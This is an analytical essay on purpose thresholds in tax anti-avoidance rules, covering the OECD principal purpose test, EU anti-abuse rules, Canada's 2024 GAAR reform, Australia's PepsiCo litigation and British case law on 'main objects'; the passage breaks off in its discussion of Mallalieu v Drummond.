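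The tax authority must first show that it is "reasonable to conclude" that obtaining the benefit was a principal purpose, but it does not need conclusive proof of anyone's intent. It has to examine the aims of everyone who set up the arrangement or took part in it, so the purpose of a bank or a parent company can count as well as the claimant's. Under the Commentary, officials should not assume a tax purpose lightly, and they usually cannot infer one from the effects of an arrangement alone. But if only the treaty benefit can reasonably explain the arrangement, they may conclude that obtaining it was a principal purpose, and the taxpayer cannot rebut this with a bare denial.

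The test is less clear when the evidence supports two explanations equally well. A reasonable official could believe either, and "reasonable to conclude", read literally, requires no more than that. Under the OECD Commentary, officials must consider different interpretations of the events objectively. This suggests a somewhat higher standard, but the OECD does not specify how probable the tax purpose must be.

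The authority must also show that obtaining the benefit was "one of the principal purposes". The Commentary gives the example of a person with mixed purposes, who moves to a treaty country before selling a property. The move may make the sale easier and help the person reinvest the money. The test can apply even if those are principal purposes, as long as obtaining a treaty benefit was another.

Under the Commentary, a purpose is not principal if the benefit was not a "principal consideration" and would not have justified entering into the arrangement. Both conditions must be met. Suppose the company that reorganises its warehouses at a cost of 5 units gets its tax gain from a treaty. With a tax gain of 4 and a commercial gain of 4, the tax gain would not have justified the reorganisation on its own, but it is hard to deny that it was a principal consideration, so this passage does not help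 the company. With a tax gain of 0.5 and a commercial gain of 9.5, both conditions are met and the tax purpose is not principal. The test is partly circular, since it defines a principal purpose by reference to a principal consideration, but it suggests that a "principal" purpose must be important in its own right and need not be larger than the others.

Under the OECD Commentary, obtaining a treaty benefit does not become a secondary purpose just because the taxpayer also obtains similar benefits under other treaties. Suppose an investor buys bonds from thirty countries through a bank whose home country has treaties with all thirty. The investor could not successfully argue that the benefit under any one treaty was a minor part of the plan. Nor can a taxpayer treat a treaty benefit as merely incidental to avoiding domestic tax.

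The words "directly or indirectly" determine which act the authority may examine. The Commentary describes a company that has taken over a loan to a foreign borrower at 4 per cent interest. Its country has no tax treaty with the borrower's country, which therefore withholds 25 per cent of the interest. The company therefore transfers the loan to a subsidiary in a third country, whose treaty with the borrower's country allows no withholding tax on the interest, and receives promissory notes paying 3.9 per cent in return. On a loan of €1 million, the yearly interest is €40,000 and the tax would have been €10,000. After the transfer, no tax is withheld, and the subsidiary passes on €39,000 and keeps €1,000.

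The loan had good commercial reasons, but the authority can refuse the exemption if one of the principal purposes of the *transfer* was to obtain it, because the benefit results indirectly from the transfer. The authority has to make that connection, but it can consider a wide range of steps. "Any arrangement or transaction" covers informal understandings as well as contracts, and even a decision to hold board meetings abroad so that a company can claim to have changed its residence.

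Under the exception in the last phrase, the taxpayer keeps the benefit if "it is established" that granting it would accord with the object and purpose of the relevant treaty provisions. The text does not specify who must establish this, but the Commentary describes it as an opportunity for the person who would otherwise lose the benefit. The taxpayer therefore has to prove what the treaty provision was for, and "established" sounds more demanding than "reasonable to conclude".

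### A benefit refused and a benefit kept

In one of the Commentary's examples, a parent company wants dividends from a foreign subsidiary. Their countries have no tax treaty, so the subsidiary's country would withhold 25 per cent. A bank in a third country would pay only 5 per cent under that country's treaty. The subsidiary issues new preferred shares, and the bank buys the usufruct of those shares (the right to their dividends) for three years, while the parent keeps the bare ownership. The bank pays the present value of the three years of dividends, discounted at the interest rate it would charge the parent on a loan.

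Suppose the dividends are €100,000 a year and the discount rate is 5 per cent. The parent receives about €272,000 at once. Over the three years, the subsidiary's country collects €15,000 in withholding tax instead of €75,000. The arrangement closely resembles a loan of €272,000 that the parent repays out of its dividends. The parent may have needed the money, but it could have taken an ordinary loan for the same sum from the same bank. The usufruct adds the lower tax rate. The OECD concludes that, unless other facts indicate otherwise, obtaining that rate was one of the principal purposes, and that granting it would be contrary to the object and purpose of the treaty. The bank therefore pays the full 25 per cent.

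In another example, the taxpayer gets the treaty benefit even though the tax purpose is even plainer. A company has owned 24 per cent of a foreign company for five years. A new treaty then gives a lower rate on dividends to companies that own at least 25 per cent, and the shareholder buys another 1 per cent primarily to get that rate. Under the OECD model, the lower rate is 5 per cent and the ordinary rate is 15 per cent. If the foreign company pays out €10 million, a 24 per cent shareholder receives €2.4 million and owes €360,000 in withholding tax, while a 25 per cent shareholder receives €2.5 million and owes €125,000.

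The purchase would satisfy even a main-purpose test, but it falls within the exception. The 25 per cent threshold is arbitrary, and the OECD considers it consistent with such a threshold to grant the benefit to a shareholder who genuinely increases its holding to reach it. The word "genuinely" presumably excludes someone who borrows the extra shares for a week around the dividend date.

The table compares these two examples with four others. The case of the 180 days is the UN committee's own addition.

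| Arrangement | Treaty benefit a principal purpose? | In accord with the treaty's object and purpose? | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bank buys three years of dividends | Yes | No | Refused |
| A builder splits a 22-month project into two contracts of 11 months, one of them with its new subsidiary, to stay under a time limit | Yes | No | Refused |
| A shareholder goes from 24 to 25 per cent | Yes | Yes | Kept |
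| A cleaning company limits its work abroad to 180 days because tax would begin after 183 | Possibly | Yes | Kept |
| A manufacturer builds a plant in the only candidate country with a treaty | No | Yes | Kept |
| A technology group buys another group's holding company, which happens to have good treaties | No | Not discussed | Kept |

None of the Commentary's examples involves an arrangement that has no tax purpose but produces a benefit contrary to the treaty's aims. In such a case, the purpose threshold alone would protect the taxpayer.

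### Does the purpose threshold do any work?

Lang (2020), in *The Signalling Function of Article 29(9) of the OECD Model*, argues that the purpose threshold does not determine whether a taxpayer is entitled to a treaty benefit. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, interpreters must consider a treaty's object and purpose in every case. If a provision read in this way does not grant a benefit, the taxpayer was never entitled to it, whatever their purposes were. If object and purpose counted only against taxpayers for whom obtaining the benefit was a principal purpose, other taxpayers could keep benefits completely incompatible with the treaty's aims, a result Lang finds very odd.

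On Lang's account, the principal purpose test has only a "signalling function". It is meant to prompt officials and courts to establish the facts carefully, and to keep a provision's aims in mind, when the taxpayer had a strong interest in the benefit. The refusal always rests on the provision that grants the benefit, such as the article on dividends. One could object that the words of a treaty normally limit how far interpretation can go, and that the test lets officials go beyond them if the taxpayer was after the benefit. Lang does not think treaty wording is that firm a limit. Many treaties exist in two or three equally authentic languages, which makes their wording more ambiguous than that of a national statute, and nobody can settle what the words mean without considering their purpose.

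The shareholder who buys the extra 1 per cent fits this account well. Nobody disputes the tax purpose, and the result depends entirely on why the treaty has a 25 per cent limit. The sale of dividends to the bank is harder for Lang. The bank really is a resident of the treaty country and paid full price for the dividends. To refuse the lower rate by interpretation alone, a court would have to read an unwritten exception for purchased dividends into the dividend article. Some courts would do this, but a court that reads tax law literally probably would not.

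The principal purpose test begins with "Notwithstanding the other provisions of this Convention", and according to the Commentary it allows states to address improper use of a treaty even if their domestic law does not. This suggests that the test has some force of its own. The Commentary also offers countries an optional clause under which a senior authority can restore a benefit lost under the test, which would be strange if nobody could lose a benefit under it. Lang answers that a finance ministry could use the clause to correct a local office that had interpreted the treaty too aggressively. That reading is possible but not the most natural one. Lang seems right that object and purpose usually decide the case, but the claim that a refusal can never rest on the test itself is less convincing.

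Lang also objects on practical grounds to relying on the purpose threshold. The test can still apply to a taxpayer who proves a commercial motive, since the tax benefit may have been another principal purpose, and there are no clear criteria for telling principal purposes from secondary ones. Because the test requires only a reasonable conclusion about purpose, Lang thinks taxpayers would have hardly any chance of showing that it did not apply, and tax authorities would largely decide for themselves when to apply it.

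The OECD's example of a manufacturer is the best evidence that a tax benefit can pass a but-for test without being a principal purpose. A growing electronics company wants to build a plant in a developing country where production is cheaper. It finds sites in three countries with similar economic and political conditions, and picks the only one that has a tax treaty with its home country. Under a but-for test, the treaty was decisive for the choice of country. The OECD still concludes that one cannot reasonably regard the treaty benefit as a principal purpose, because the company built the plant to expand and to lower its costs.

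So the threshold can protect a taxpayer who openly took the treaty into account, but this depends on how the act is described. The main reasons for building a plant are commercial, whereas the treaty was the only reason left for choosing this country over two equally good ones. The Commentary uses the broader description without explaining why. It then adds that the benefit would accord with the treaty's object anyway, because treaties are meant to encourage cross-border investment. The company would have won on that ground alone, which makes the example more consistent with Lang's position.

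Luc De Broe and Joris Luts complained in 2015 that the test distributes the burden of proof unfairly, because the authority needs only a reasonable conclusion while the taxpayer must establish the exception. This matters more when a provision's purpose is hard to identify. The shareholder in the 25 per cent example can cite that figure in the treaty, and the manufacturer has a factory to show. If the provision has no evident aim, the taxpayer may have to prove what two governments wanted when they negotiated it decades ago.

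Other critics worry about the breadth of the test. Cohen collects some of their comparisons, which include a nuclear weapon, the COVID virus and Sauron's ring. Robert Stack, who negotiated for the United States, feared that a company could fail the test merely by acting on the advice of its own tax department. An example in the Commentary addresses this fear fairly directly. A multinational group sets up a regional company to provide accounting, legal and financing services to five subsidiaries. It chooses the location mainly for reasons such as skilled workers, political stability, a sophisticated banking industry and a wide network of tax treaties. The OECD would not refuse the treaty benefits, as long as the company runs a real business with its own staff. A tax department could certainly have recommended the location for its treaties, so Stack's fear is hard to square with the Commentary,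 though a court need not follow it.

Some scholars want the test to be broad. Cohen cites Błażej Kuźniacki's call for states to apply it "in the broadest manner" to minimise abuse. A broad test may well deter planners who would go as far as a precise rule allowed, but it could also deter investments that the treaty partners want. In another of the Commentary's examples, an institutional investor runs its regional investments through a company with an experienced local management team. The source state would withhold 10 per cent of dividends paid directly to the investor, but only 5 per cent of dividends paid to the regional company. On dividends of €1 million, the structure saves €50,000. The treaty network was among the main reasons for choosing the location, so under the broadest reading the benefit was plausibly a principal purpose, and the investor would have to rely on the exception.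 The OECD would allow the benefit unless other facts showed that the investment was part of an arrangement with such a purpose.

Cohen expects the dispute to matter less over time. A law against driving at an "unreasonable" speed is vague at first, but drivers know much more once courts have ruled that 80 miles per hour was unreasonable and 70 was not. Court rulings may make the principal purpose test more like a rule in the same way. The Commentary has already started this process, since its 25 per cent example gives shareholders nearly as much certainty as a written rule would.

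Cohen also predicts that some countries will interpret the test narrowly to attract multinational companies, while others will use it aggressively. But the country that refuses a benefit is usually the source state, and an investor gains little from a lenient interpretation anywhere else. For example, a company in Luxembourg or Ireland that earns income in India needs India to interpret the test narrowly.

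### The first decisions on the test

India has supplied the early case law. Bennett Jones' *Jared Mackey and Wade Ritchie Analyze the SC Lowy Case* (2025) says a ruling of the Delhi income tax tribunal is understood to be the first decision on the test in the world. According to Mondaq's *International tax update landmark ruling on SC Lowy*, SC Lowy, a Luxembourg company with a Cayman Islands parent, claimed exemption in India for business income of 23.7 million rupees and capital gains of 374.6 million. The Indian authority replied that the company was a conduit without economic substance and that the principal purpose of the arrangement was to obtain treaty benefits.

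The tribunal ruled for the company. TaxTMI's *Luxembourg Firm Wins India Tax Treaty Benefits Despite Cayman Ties* lists the evidence that persuaded the tribunal: a certificate of tax residence, tax returns, operating expenses in Luxembourg and investments outside India. The tribunal reasoned that obtaining treaty benefits could not be the principal purpose of a company with real economic activity and an existence of its own.

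This reasoning, at least as TaxTMI summarises it, seems to set the threshold too high. Real activity shows that the company had some purpose other than tax, and may show that tax was not the leading one, but obtaining treaty benefits could still have been one of the principal purposes. An investment fund can employ people in Luxembourg, invest in several countries and still have chosen Luxembourg largely for its treaties. The regional companies in the Commentary also have real staff and functions, but the OECD treats these as evidence to weigh alongside the reasons for the location.

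The Mumbai tribunal decided *Sky High Appeal XLIII Leasing Company* on 13 August 2025. According to International Tax Review's *MFN argument comes back to bite Indian tax department on the MLI*, the taxpayers were Irish companies that leased out aircraft and claimed that India could not tax their rental income. They won mainly because the Indian government had not issued a separate notification bringing the principal purpose test into the India–Ireland treaty, although both countries had ratified the Multilateral Instrument. Following a 2023 judgment of India's Supreme Court, the tribunal held that the test had no effect in domestic law without such a notification.

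The tribunal also considered what would have happened if the test had applied. Taxsutra reports that it thought the exemption consistent with the treaty's object and purpose, which would have been enough under the exception. Saraf and Partners' *Non-enforceability of Multilateral Instrument for Tax Treaty benefit denial without valid notification* describes the "true enquiry", in the tribunal's view, as whether one of the principal purposes was to obtain the benefit, "divorced from genuine commercial considerations". The last phrase does not appear in the test. If a tax purpose counts only when no genuine commercial considerations accompany it, almost every mixed-motive act falls outside the test, and the lowest of the usual thresholds becomes close to a sole-purpose test.

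The tribunal may only have meant that officials should separate the tax purpose from the commercial ones before they weigh it. In any case, it was resisting a crude use of the test, in which a company would automatically lose its treaty benefits because of where its group's ultimate parent is located. Under the Commentary too, officials cannot usually infer a purpose from such facts alone.

TaxGuru reports that *Sky High* began a line of similar Mumbai rulings, and that much of India's recent action against treaty shopping could be undone if they survive on appeal. In *India government notification is required to give effect to the MLI provisions*, BDO expects higher courts to take up the issue. These rulings do little to show where the line falls between a principal and a secondary purpose, which Cohen's drivers would need to know. The English *Burlington* judgment of 2026 does not show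 this either, because it concerned an older treaty clause with different wording.

### From "sole aim" to "one of the main purposes" in EU law

The EU reached the same threshold less directly. In *Halifax* (2006), a case about value added tax (VAT), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a transaction could be abusive only if its "essential aim" was a tax advantage. Italy's highest court then asked whether this meant the sole aim. In its case, *Part Service* (2008), two related companies had divided an ordinary vehicle lease between them so that much of the customer's payment was exempt from VAT. The Court of Justice answered that it was enough for the tax advantage to be the principal aim, but in *Newey* (2013) it again described abuse as an artificial arrangement with the "sole aim" of obtaining a tax advantage.

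EU legislation also changed unevenly. A 1990 directive on cross-border mergers already covered operations with tax avoidance as "one of" their principal objectives. In 2012 the European Commission recommended a general rule that applied only if tax avoidance was the "essential" purpose, meaning that any other purpose was negligible at most. It repeated the word "essential" in its January 2016 proposal for the Anti-Tax Avoidance Directive, but the member states lowered the threshold before adopting the directive that July. Article 6, which France enacted as article 205 A, applies if the tax advantage was "the main purpose or one of the main purposes". The Court of Justice adopted similar language in 2019, in judgments on dividends and interest that Danish companies paid to holding companies elsewhere in the EU.

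Like its French copy, article 6 applies only to arrangements that are not "genuine", that is, those without valid commercial reasons. The treaty test has no such condition. Kluwer Tax Blog's *Foreseeing the impact of X GmbH* (2019) suggests using the OECD's examples to interpret the EU standard, with suitable adjustments, because the Court of Justice had given so little guidance. This works well enough for the purpose threshold, which is almost identical in the two tests. The results can still differ, because the treaty test treats real staff and functions as evidence about why someone set up a company, while under article 6 they can make the arrangement genuine, and then the rule does not apply even if tax was one of the main purposes.

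The Parent-Subsidiary Directive, which exempts many dividends between related EU companies from tax, has had a rule with the same two conditions since 2015. The Court of Justice applied it in *Nordcurrent* on 3 April 2025. According to Loyens & Loeff's *CJEU rules on the application of the GAAR under the PSD*, this was the Court's first judgment on using the rule to deny a parent company's exemption for dividends it receives. CFE, a European association of tax advisers, stresses that a tax authority needs both a non-genuine arrangement and an intention to obtain an advantage that defeats the directive's aims. The authority also has to consider how the arrangement changed over time, not only when the subsidiary paid the dividend.

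The judgment makes it harder to assume that there was a tax advantage. According to *Nordcurrent group* (2025), the authority has to consider the overall tax burden on the investment, not just the exemption. If a subsidiary has already paid 19 per cent abroad on profits that its parent's country would have taxed at 15 per cent, exempting the dividend may only prevent double taxation. The parent may still have acted to obtain the exemption, but it would be difficult to call that a purpose of reducing tax.

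*Neo Group*, another Lithuanian case, tests how far genuine ownership protects a company. The company paid dividends to its parent in Cyprus, and the Lithuanian authority alleged that the arrangement was meant to avoid tax on them. Berbari (2026), in *Neo Group (C-203/25)*, observes that for years much of the practical response to the directive's rule has been to show substance in the holding company, meaning real people, real decisions and a genuine right to the dividends. Law360's *EU Top Court Poised To Clarify Cross-Border Tax Rules* announced a ruling on whether authorities can refuse the exemption even when the dividends go to a genuine parent company. In a non-binding opinion in May 2026, Advocate General Juliane Kokott had advised the Court that abuse was possible even if the parent was the true owner of the dividends, but only in exceptional cases, according to In Principle's *Withholding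 tax again before the Court of Justice in C-203/25, Neo Group*.

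## What happened when Canada and Australia lowered the threshold?

The early rulings on the treaty test show little about how much difference a lower threshold makes. Canada and Australia allow a closer comparison. In 2024 Canada lowered the threshold in its general anti-avoidance rule but kept the rule's basic structure. Australia kept the higher threshold in its general rule and used a lower one in separate provisions for multinational companies.

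### Canada's "primarily" test

Canada's rule, section 245 of its Income Tax Act, dates from 1988. It applies if a taxpayer obtains a tax benefit from an "avoidance transaction" that misuses or abuses the tax provisions. The definition of an avoidance transaction includes the purpose threshold. The misuse requirement is Canada's object-and-purpose condition.

Under the old version of Canada's *Income Tax Act*, a transaction that produced a tax benefit was an avoidance transaction unless one could reasonably consider that the taxpayer had undertaken it "primarily for bona fide purposes other than to obtain the tax benefit". This differs slightly from an ordinary main-purpose test because the non-tax purposes had to outweigh the tax purpose. With a tax gain of 4 and a commercial gain of 6, the warehouse reorganisation would not have been an avoidance transaction. If both gains were 4, neither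 purpose would have outweighed the other, so the company presumably could not have relied on the exception, even though tax was not its main purpose.

The Department of Finance Canada argued for a lower threshold in *Modernizing and Strengthening the General Anti-Avoidance Rule* in August 2022. From 1988 to March 2021, the tax authority considered the rule in about 1,600 cases at the audit stage and applied it in more than 1,300. But in about 29 per cent of the cases since 2005 in which courts found that the rule did not apply, it was because there was no avoidance transaction.

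In *Swirsky*, one spouse sold shares in a family business to the other. The sale helped refinance a shareholder loan and created losses that the seller could use. It also protected assets from creditors, which the Tax Court of Canada held was its primary purpose. The judge accepted that the loan planning was "one of the main purposes", but that was not enough to trigger the rule under the old wording.

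*Loblaw* concerned a finance company that had earned money in a low-tax country. The judge found that the company had misused a tax provision and that the tax benefit was clearly one of its purposes. The rule still did not apply because two non-tax purposes outweighed the tax one, although the judge thought it a close call. One of the purposes counted as non-tax was to avoid *foreign* tax. The Department of Finance objected that the result should not depend on whether a scheme saves more tax abroad than in Canada. It gave the example of a transaction whose purpose is 40 per cent commercial, 35 per cent foreign tax and 25 per cent Canadian tax. The commercial purpose outweighs the Canadian tax purpose by 40 to 25, but the two tax purposes together outweigh the commercial one by 60 to 40.

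The department was also concerned about tax planning inside a larger commercial decision. In *Canadian Pacific*, a company borrowed in Australian dollars, and the tax planning lay in the choice of currency. The court held that the primary purpose of the loan was to raise capital. If the company had borrowed first and then converted the loan into Australian dollars, the primary purpose of the conversion would probably have been to save tax. In *Spruce Credit*, a deposit insurer returned money to its member credit unions as dividends, which gave them a better tax result than a refund of their earlier contributions would have. The Federal Court of Appeal also found no avoidance transaction in that case, and remarked that tax can play an important role in a choice without being its primary purpose.

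### The new wording

The consultation paper proposed three remedies. Parliament could list purposes that do not count as genuine, such as saving foreign tax. It could also extend the word "transaction" to cover a choice between ways of doing something, or it could lower the threshold. The government chose only the third. *Tax Measures* (Government of Canada, 2023) explains that the new test would cover transactions with a significant avoidance purpose, but not those in which tax was simply a consideration. The government expected the lower threshold to deal with foreign tax as well.

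The paper had argued that this choice would spare judges from ranking purposes that are hard to measure, and that advisers would gain less by adding commercial "window dressing" to a tax scheme. It also said that the wording would match other Canadian provisions and the general rules of the United Kingdom and the EU, and that the misuse test would still protect acceptable planning.

Canada's Parliament enacted the change on 20 June 2024 for transactions from 1 January of that year. Under the amended *Income Tax Act*, a transaction that produces a tax benefit is an avoidance transaction unless obtaining the benefit can reasonably be considered "not one of the main purposes for undertaking or arranging" it.

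The double negative could matter when the evidence is so evenly balanced that a judge could reasonably conclude either that tax was a main purpose or that it was not. Read literally, the Canadian text then favours the taxpayer, because the more innocent view is reasonable. The treaty test, with its "reasonable to conclude", favours the tax authority. So does the definition of an avoidance transaction in the Government of Canada's *Income Tax Act* rules on reporting tax schemes, which is worded positively and is met if one of the main purposes may reasonably be considered to be a tax benefit. Courts may not give the difference much weight, because the Department of Finance Canada's *Explanatory Notes Relating to the Income Tax Act* (2023) describe the lower threshold as the only intended effect of the redrafting.

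A tax purpose can be substantial and still fall below the new threshold. In *Gerbro Holdings*, a case about a different provision, the Federal Court of Appeal accepted that deferring tax was a substantial purpose of some investments but not "one of the main reasons" for them. For this reason the consultation paper had also considered "one of the purposes", a "material purpose" and a "non-incidental purpose".

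### Economic substance and the penalty

The reform also changed the third condition. If a transaction, or the series it belongs to, is "significantly lacking in economic substance", this is now an important consideration that tends to indicate misuse or abuse. An earlier draft would have created a presumption of abuse that the taxpayer could rebut. The department dropped that version because courts might have treated it as a mere shift in the burden of proof.

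The Act lists three factors that may establish a lack of substance. One is that the taxpayer's chances of profit and loss are practically the same as before, for instance because the money moved in a circle. Another is that the expected tax benefit exceeds the expected non-tax return. A deal that saves $150 in tax and has a 2 per cent chance of earning $1,000 would meet this second factor, because the expected return is $20. Foreign tax savings do not count as a return, so a deal that saves $60 of foreign tax and $50 of Canadian tax and earns $1 would also meet the second factor.

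The remaining factor is that the "entire, or almost entire" purpose was to obtain the tax benefit, which is close to a sole-purpose test. The strength of the tax purpose can therefore matter twice in Canada, because a main purpose is enough to bring a transaction within the rule, and a nearly exclusive one is also evidence of abuse.

A transaction made entirely to save tax can still be legitimate, even if it lacks economic substance. The explanatory notes give the example of Carly, an investor who pays $100 for a share in a mining company. The share comes with tax deductions and credits for exploration costs, and without them it would be worth $83.33. She sells it as soon as she can and loses $16.67, but her federal tax falls by $39.35, so she gains $22.68 overall. Her entire purpose was to save tax, and the investment arguably lacks economic substance. The department still considers it legitimate,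 because Parliament created the tax benefits to help exploration companies raise money, and the company keeps Carly's $100.

Canada's new penalty is 25 per cent of the extra tax and lost refundable credits that result from applying the rule. A company that avoided $100,000 in tax would owe $25,000 on top of that tax. The French legislature, by contrast, left the automatic surcharge out of its lower-threshold rule. Canadian taxpayers can avoid the penalty by disclosing the transaction to the tax authority, even if they have no duty to report it. Disclosure is not an admission that the rule applies. Taxpayers can also avoid the penalty by showing that they reasonably relied on official guidance or a court decision about an identical or almost identical transaction. According to PwC's *Tax Insights* (2023), the reform also gives the authority three more years to reassess.

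### Objections and official guidance

Business groups saw no need for a major change. The Canadian Chamber of Commerce (2022) thought the old rule generally struck an appropriate balance between protecting revenue and giving predictable results. In a second submission, the Canadian Chamber of Commerce (2023) quoted a 1988 article by David Dodge, a senior finance official when the rule was introduced. Dodge wrote that the rule relied mainly on the non-tax purpose test because misuse or abuse could not practically serve as its basis.

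Lowering the purpose threshold creates a serious difficulty for the reform, because more transactions then depend on the misuse test alone. The government answered that the misuse test protects acceptable planning, but in its own consultation paper it complained that the object and purpose of a provision can be difficult to ascertain. It also acknowledged there that the old threshold had spared mainly commercial transactions this more complex inquiry. A taxpayer with a sound commercial deal and a large tax saving may still win under the new rule, but will more often have to argue about what Parliament intended. Pooja Mihailovich of the law firm Osler warned in Bloomberg Law's *Plan to Change Canada’s Tax Avoidance Rule Raises More Questions* that the changes might create uncertainty.

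The Canada Revenue Agency has not fully updated its public guidance to reflect the new threshold. *General anti-avoidance rule (GAAR)* mentions the penalty in force since June 2024, but still explains that the agency generally considers the rule when someone makes a transaction "mainly" to avoid, defer or reduce tax. Its passage on treaty abuse refers to the "primary purpose". These descriptions fit the old test better than the new one. They may only be loosely worded, and they don't bind a court, but a taxpayer who relied on them could underestimate how widely the rule applies. The page also refers to separate documents on the amended rule, including one on post-mortem "pipeline" transactions.

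### "Dominant" and "a principal" in Australia

Australia's general anti-avoidance rule, in Part IVA of its Income Tax Assessment Act 1936, requires obtaining a tax benefit to be the dominant purpose, meaning the most influential one. In 2017 Parliament added to Part IVA a diverted profits tax aimed at multinational groups that shift profits out of Australia. The tax applies if a company entered into a scheme for "a principal purpose" of obtaining a tax benefit, or of obtaining one and also reducing foreign tax.

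A scheme can have only one dominant purpose but several principal ones, so tax can be a principal purpose even when a commercial one outweighs it. Much of this difference comes from the word "a", since "principal" on its own can also mean "leading". Even specialists sometimes omit the "a". JWS (2025) describes the issue in the PepsiCo case as whether "the principal purpose" was to obtain a tax benefit, which would be much harder to prove.

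The tax authority must also identify a tax benefit, which is a separate question from purpose. It has to compare what happened with what would reasonably have happened without the scheme. Lawyers call this alternative a "postulate". If there is no reasonable alternative in which the company pays more tax, the authority's case fails, whatever the company's purpose was.

### The PepsiCo litigation

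Two American companies, PepsiCo and Stokely-Van Camp, own the brands Pepsi, Mountain Dew and Gatorade. In 2009 they made agreements with Schweppes Australia, an unrelated bottler. Schweppes would buy the drink concentrate at an agreed price and could use the trade marks, but the agreements provided for no royalty. A PepsiCo company in Singapore made the concentrate. An Australian company in the group sold it to Schweppes, kept a small margin and sent the rest of the money to Singapore. In the two years to June 2019, Schweppes paid about A$240 million.

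The Commissioner of Taxation argued that part of this price was really a royalty for the brands, and that the American companies owed withholding tax on it. If they did not, the Commissioner argued, they owed diverted profits tax instead, because they had arranged matters to avoid the withholding tax. According to Conventus Law, the rate was 5 per cent for the withholding tax and 40 per cent for the diverted profits tax.

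Eleven judges in three courts considered the dispute.

| Judges | Was part of the price a royalty? | Withholding tax due? | Diverted profits tax due? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Court, 2023: Moshinsky | Yes | Yes | Would have been, without the withholding tax |
| Full Federal Court, 2024: Perram, Jackman | No | No | No |
| Full Federal Court, 2024: Colvin | Yes | No | Yes |
| High Court, 2025: Gordon, Edelman, Steward, Gleeson | No | No | No |
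| High Court, 2025: Gageler, Jagot, Beech-Jones | Yes | No | Yes |

In the Federal Court of Australia's *PepsiCo, Inc v Commissioner of Taxation* (2023), Justice Moshinsky did not need to decide on the diverted profits tax, but considered it for completeness. He concluded that one of the companies' principal purposes was to avoid Australian withholding tax and to reduce American tax. On appeal, the majority noted that this was the first litigation on the diverted profits tax, and ruled for the companies.

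The Commissioner then lost four to three in the High Court of Australia in *Commissioner of Taxation v PepsiCo Inc* (2025). All seven judges rejected the withholding tax because the American companies had not received or derived the payments in the sense the statute required. The majority also held that the price did not include a royalty. Pasialis and Wang (2025) explain in *High Court confirms no royalty withholding tax and no diverted profits tax* that the claim for diverted profits tax failed because there was no reasonable alternative postulate, and therefore no tax benefit. LSJ Online reports that the majority added that even if there had been a benefit, PepsiCo did not have a principal purpose of obtaining it.

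The three dissenting judges thought there was a tax benefit, so they had to decide the purpose question. They found a principal purpose and agreed with Justice Colvin that the companies owed the diverted profits tax. The majority's decision rested on the absence of a tax benefit, with purpose as a second line of reasoning.

The undisputed facts could support either view of purpose. PepsiCo had sold concentrate to independent bottlers since the early 1900s, always with a licence for the brand, so the basic arrangement was not invented to avoid this tax. But the terms of its bottling agreements varied a good deal, and how they expressed the price was negotiable. The companies could perhaps have charged separately for the brands.

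The table shows a closer connection with the royalty question. The five judges who thought that part of the price was a royalty would also have imposed the diverted profits tax, and the other six rejected both. A judge who believes that Schweppes was paying for the brands has much more reason to imagine an agreement with an express royalty, and therefore a tax benefit, than one who believes that it paid only for concentrate. The judges seem to have disagreed mainly about what Schweppes was buying, and less about how strong a purpose must be to count as principal.

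### Did the new words change any results?

*Swirsky* is the clearest evidence that a lower threshold can change the result. The judge found that the loan planning was one of the main purposes, which would meet Canada's new threshold. In *Loblaw*, a judge would still have to decide whether the tax purpose was a main one, but could hardly say no after calling the comparison of purposes close. Since that judge also found a misuse, the anti-avoidance rule would probably have applied under the new threshold. Both courts decided these cases on other technical grounds, so their remarks about the rule were not necessary to the result.

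The change is less certain to affect cases like *Canadian Pacific*. Parliament did not extend "transaction" to cover choices, so a court can still look at the loan as a whole and find that the company borrowed because it needed capital. But under the new wording that finding no longer decides the case, because saving tax may have been a second main purpose of the loan.

The lower threshold also could have changed only some of the results. About 71 per cent of the losses that the Canadian government counted were unrelated to the avoidance-transaction test. In the other 29 per cent, the government would still have had to show a misuse, and some taxpayers would have won on that ground instead.

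The result in PepsiCo did not depend on the lower threshold. The majority found that tax was not a principal purpose, so it could not have been the dominant one, and the companies would have won under either test. The dissenters found that it was a principal purpose, but they did not have to decide whether it was also dominant. Mallesons' *PepsiCo prevails in High Court, but how long will refreshment last?* points out that the case may still affect the general rule, because the two rules share other requirements, including a tax benefit.

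Later Canadian cases will be hard to compare with the older ones. The new threshold applies only to transactions from 2024, and audits and appeals often take years. The economic-substance rule started on the same date and the penalty a few months later, so if the government begins to win more often, the threshold will be only one possible reason. The penalty may also discourage some of the schemes that would have tested the threshold. A judgment would be more informative if the court applied the anti-avoidance rule after finding that tax was a main purpose but weaker than the commercial one.

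## How do courts decide that a purpose is a main one?

In 2024 the Court of Appeal of England and Wales found that a company had borrowed $4 billion for two main purposes, one commercial and the other to save tax. The judges relied on older cases about a takeover, a barrister's clothes and an accountant's curtains to decide how to identify a company's purpose and when a purpose is important enough to be a main one.

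### What the taxpayer intended

British tax law used the phrase "one of their main objects" long before the treaty test existed. ("Object" and "purpose" mean the same in these cases.) The leading case on the phrase is *Brebner* (1967), summarised in *CFM38167*, a page of the staff manual of HMRC, the British tax authority. The bidder there wanted to take over a company and would probably have ended its business. The directors had commercial interests that depended on the company, so they and some others made a higher offer and bought most of the shares with a bank loan.

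The buyers wanted to use the company's surplus cash of £75,000 to repay the bank. If the company had paid it out as a dividend, surtax, an extra tax on high incomes, would have left them too little to repay the loan. The company instead turned its reserves into new shares, reduced its capital with a court's approval, and returned the money to the shareholders as untaxed capital. The tax authority could cancel this tax advantage if obtaining it was one of the main objects of the transactions. The Special Commissioners, the tribunal that found the facts, decided that it was not. The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, saw no reason to interfere.

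Lord Pearce held that the tribunal had to look at intention, because an object is subjective. Lord Upjohn, another of the judges, added that when there are two ways to carry out a genuine deal, choosing the one with less tax does not necessarily make tax a main object, because no sensible businessman would do otherwise. A tribunal can still conclude from the evidence that tax was a main object. In a 2014 leasing case about Lloyds TSB, quoted in HMRC's *CFM38135*, the Court of Appeal held that obtaining tax allowances could be a main object of the way transactions were structured even if each transaction had a genuine commercial purpose.

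### Unconscious purposes and unavoidable effects

Even under a subjective test, the taxpayer's own account is not decisive, as the House of Lords held in *Mallalieu v Drummond* (1983). A barrister claimed a deduction for about £500 that she had spent on replacing, laundering and cleaning her court clothes. Professional guidance required dark suits or dresses with long sleeves and high necks. She had plenty of other clothes, and bought these only because she could not appear in court without them or something similar. The tribunal accepted that she had not thought about warmth or decency.

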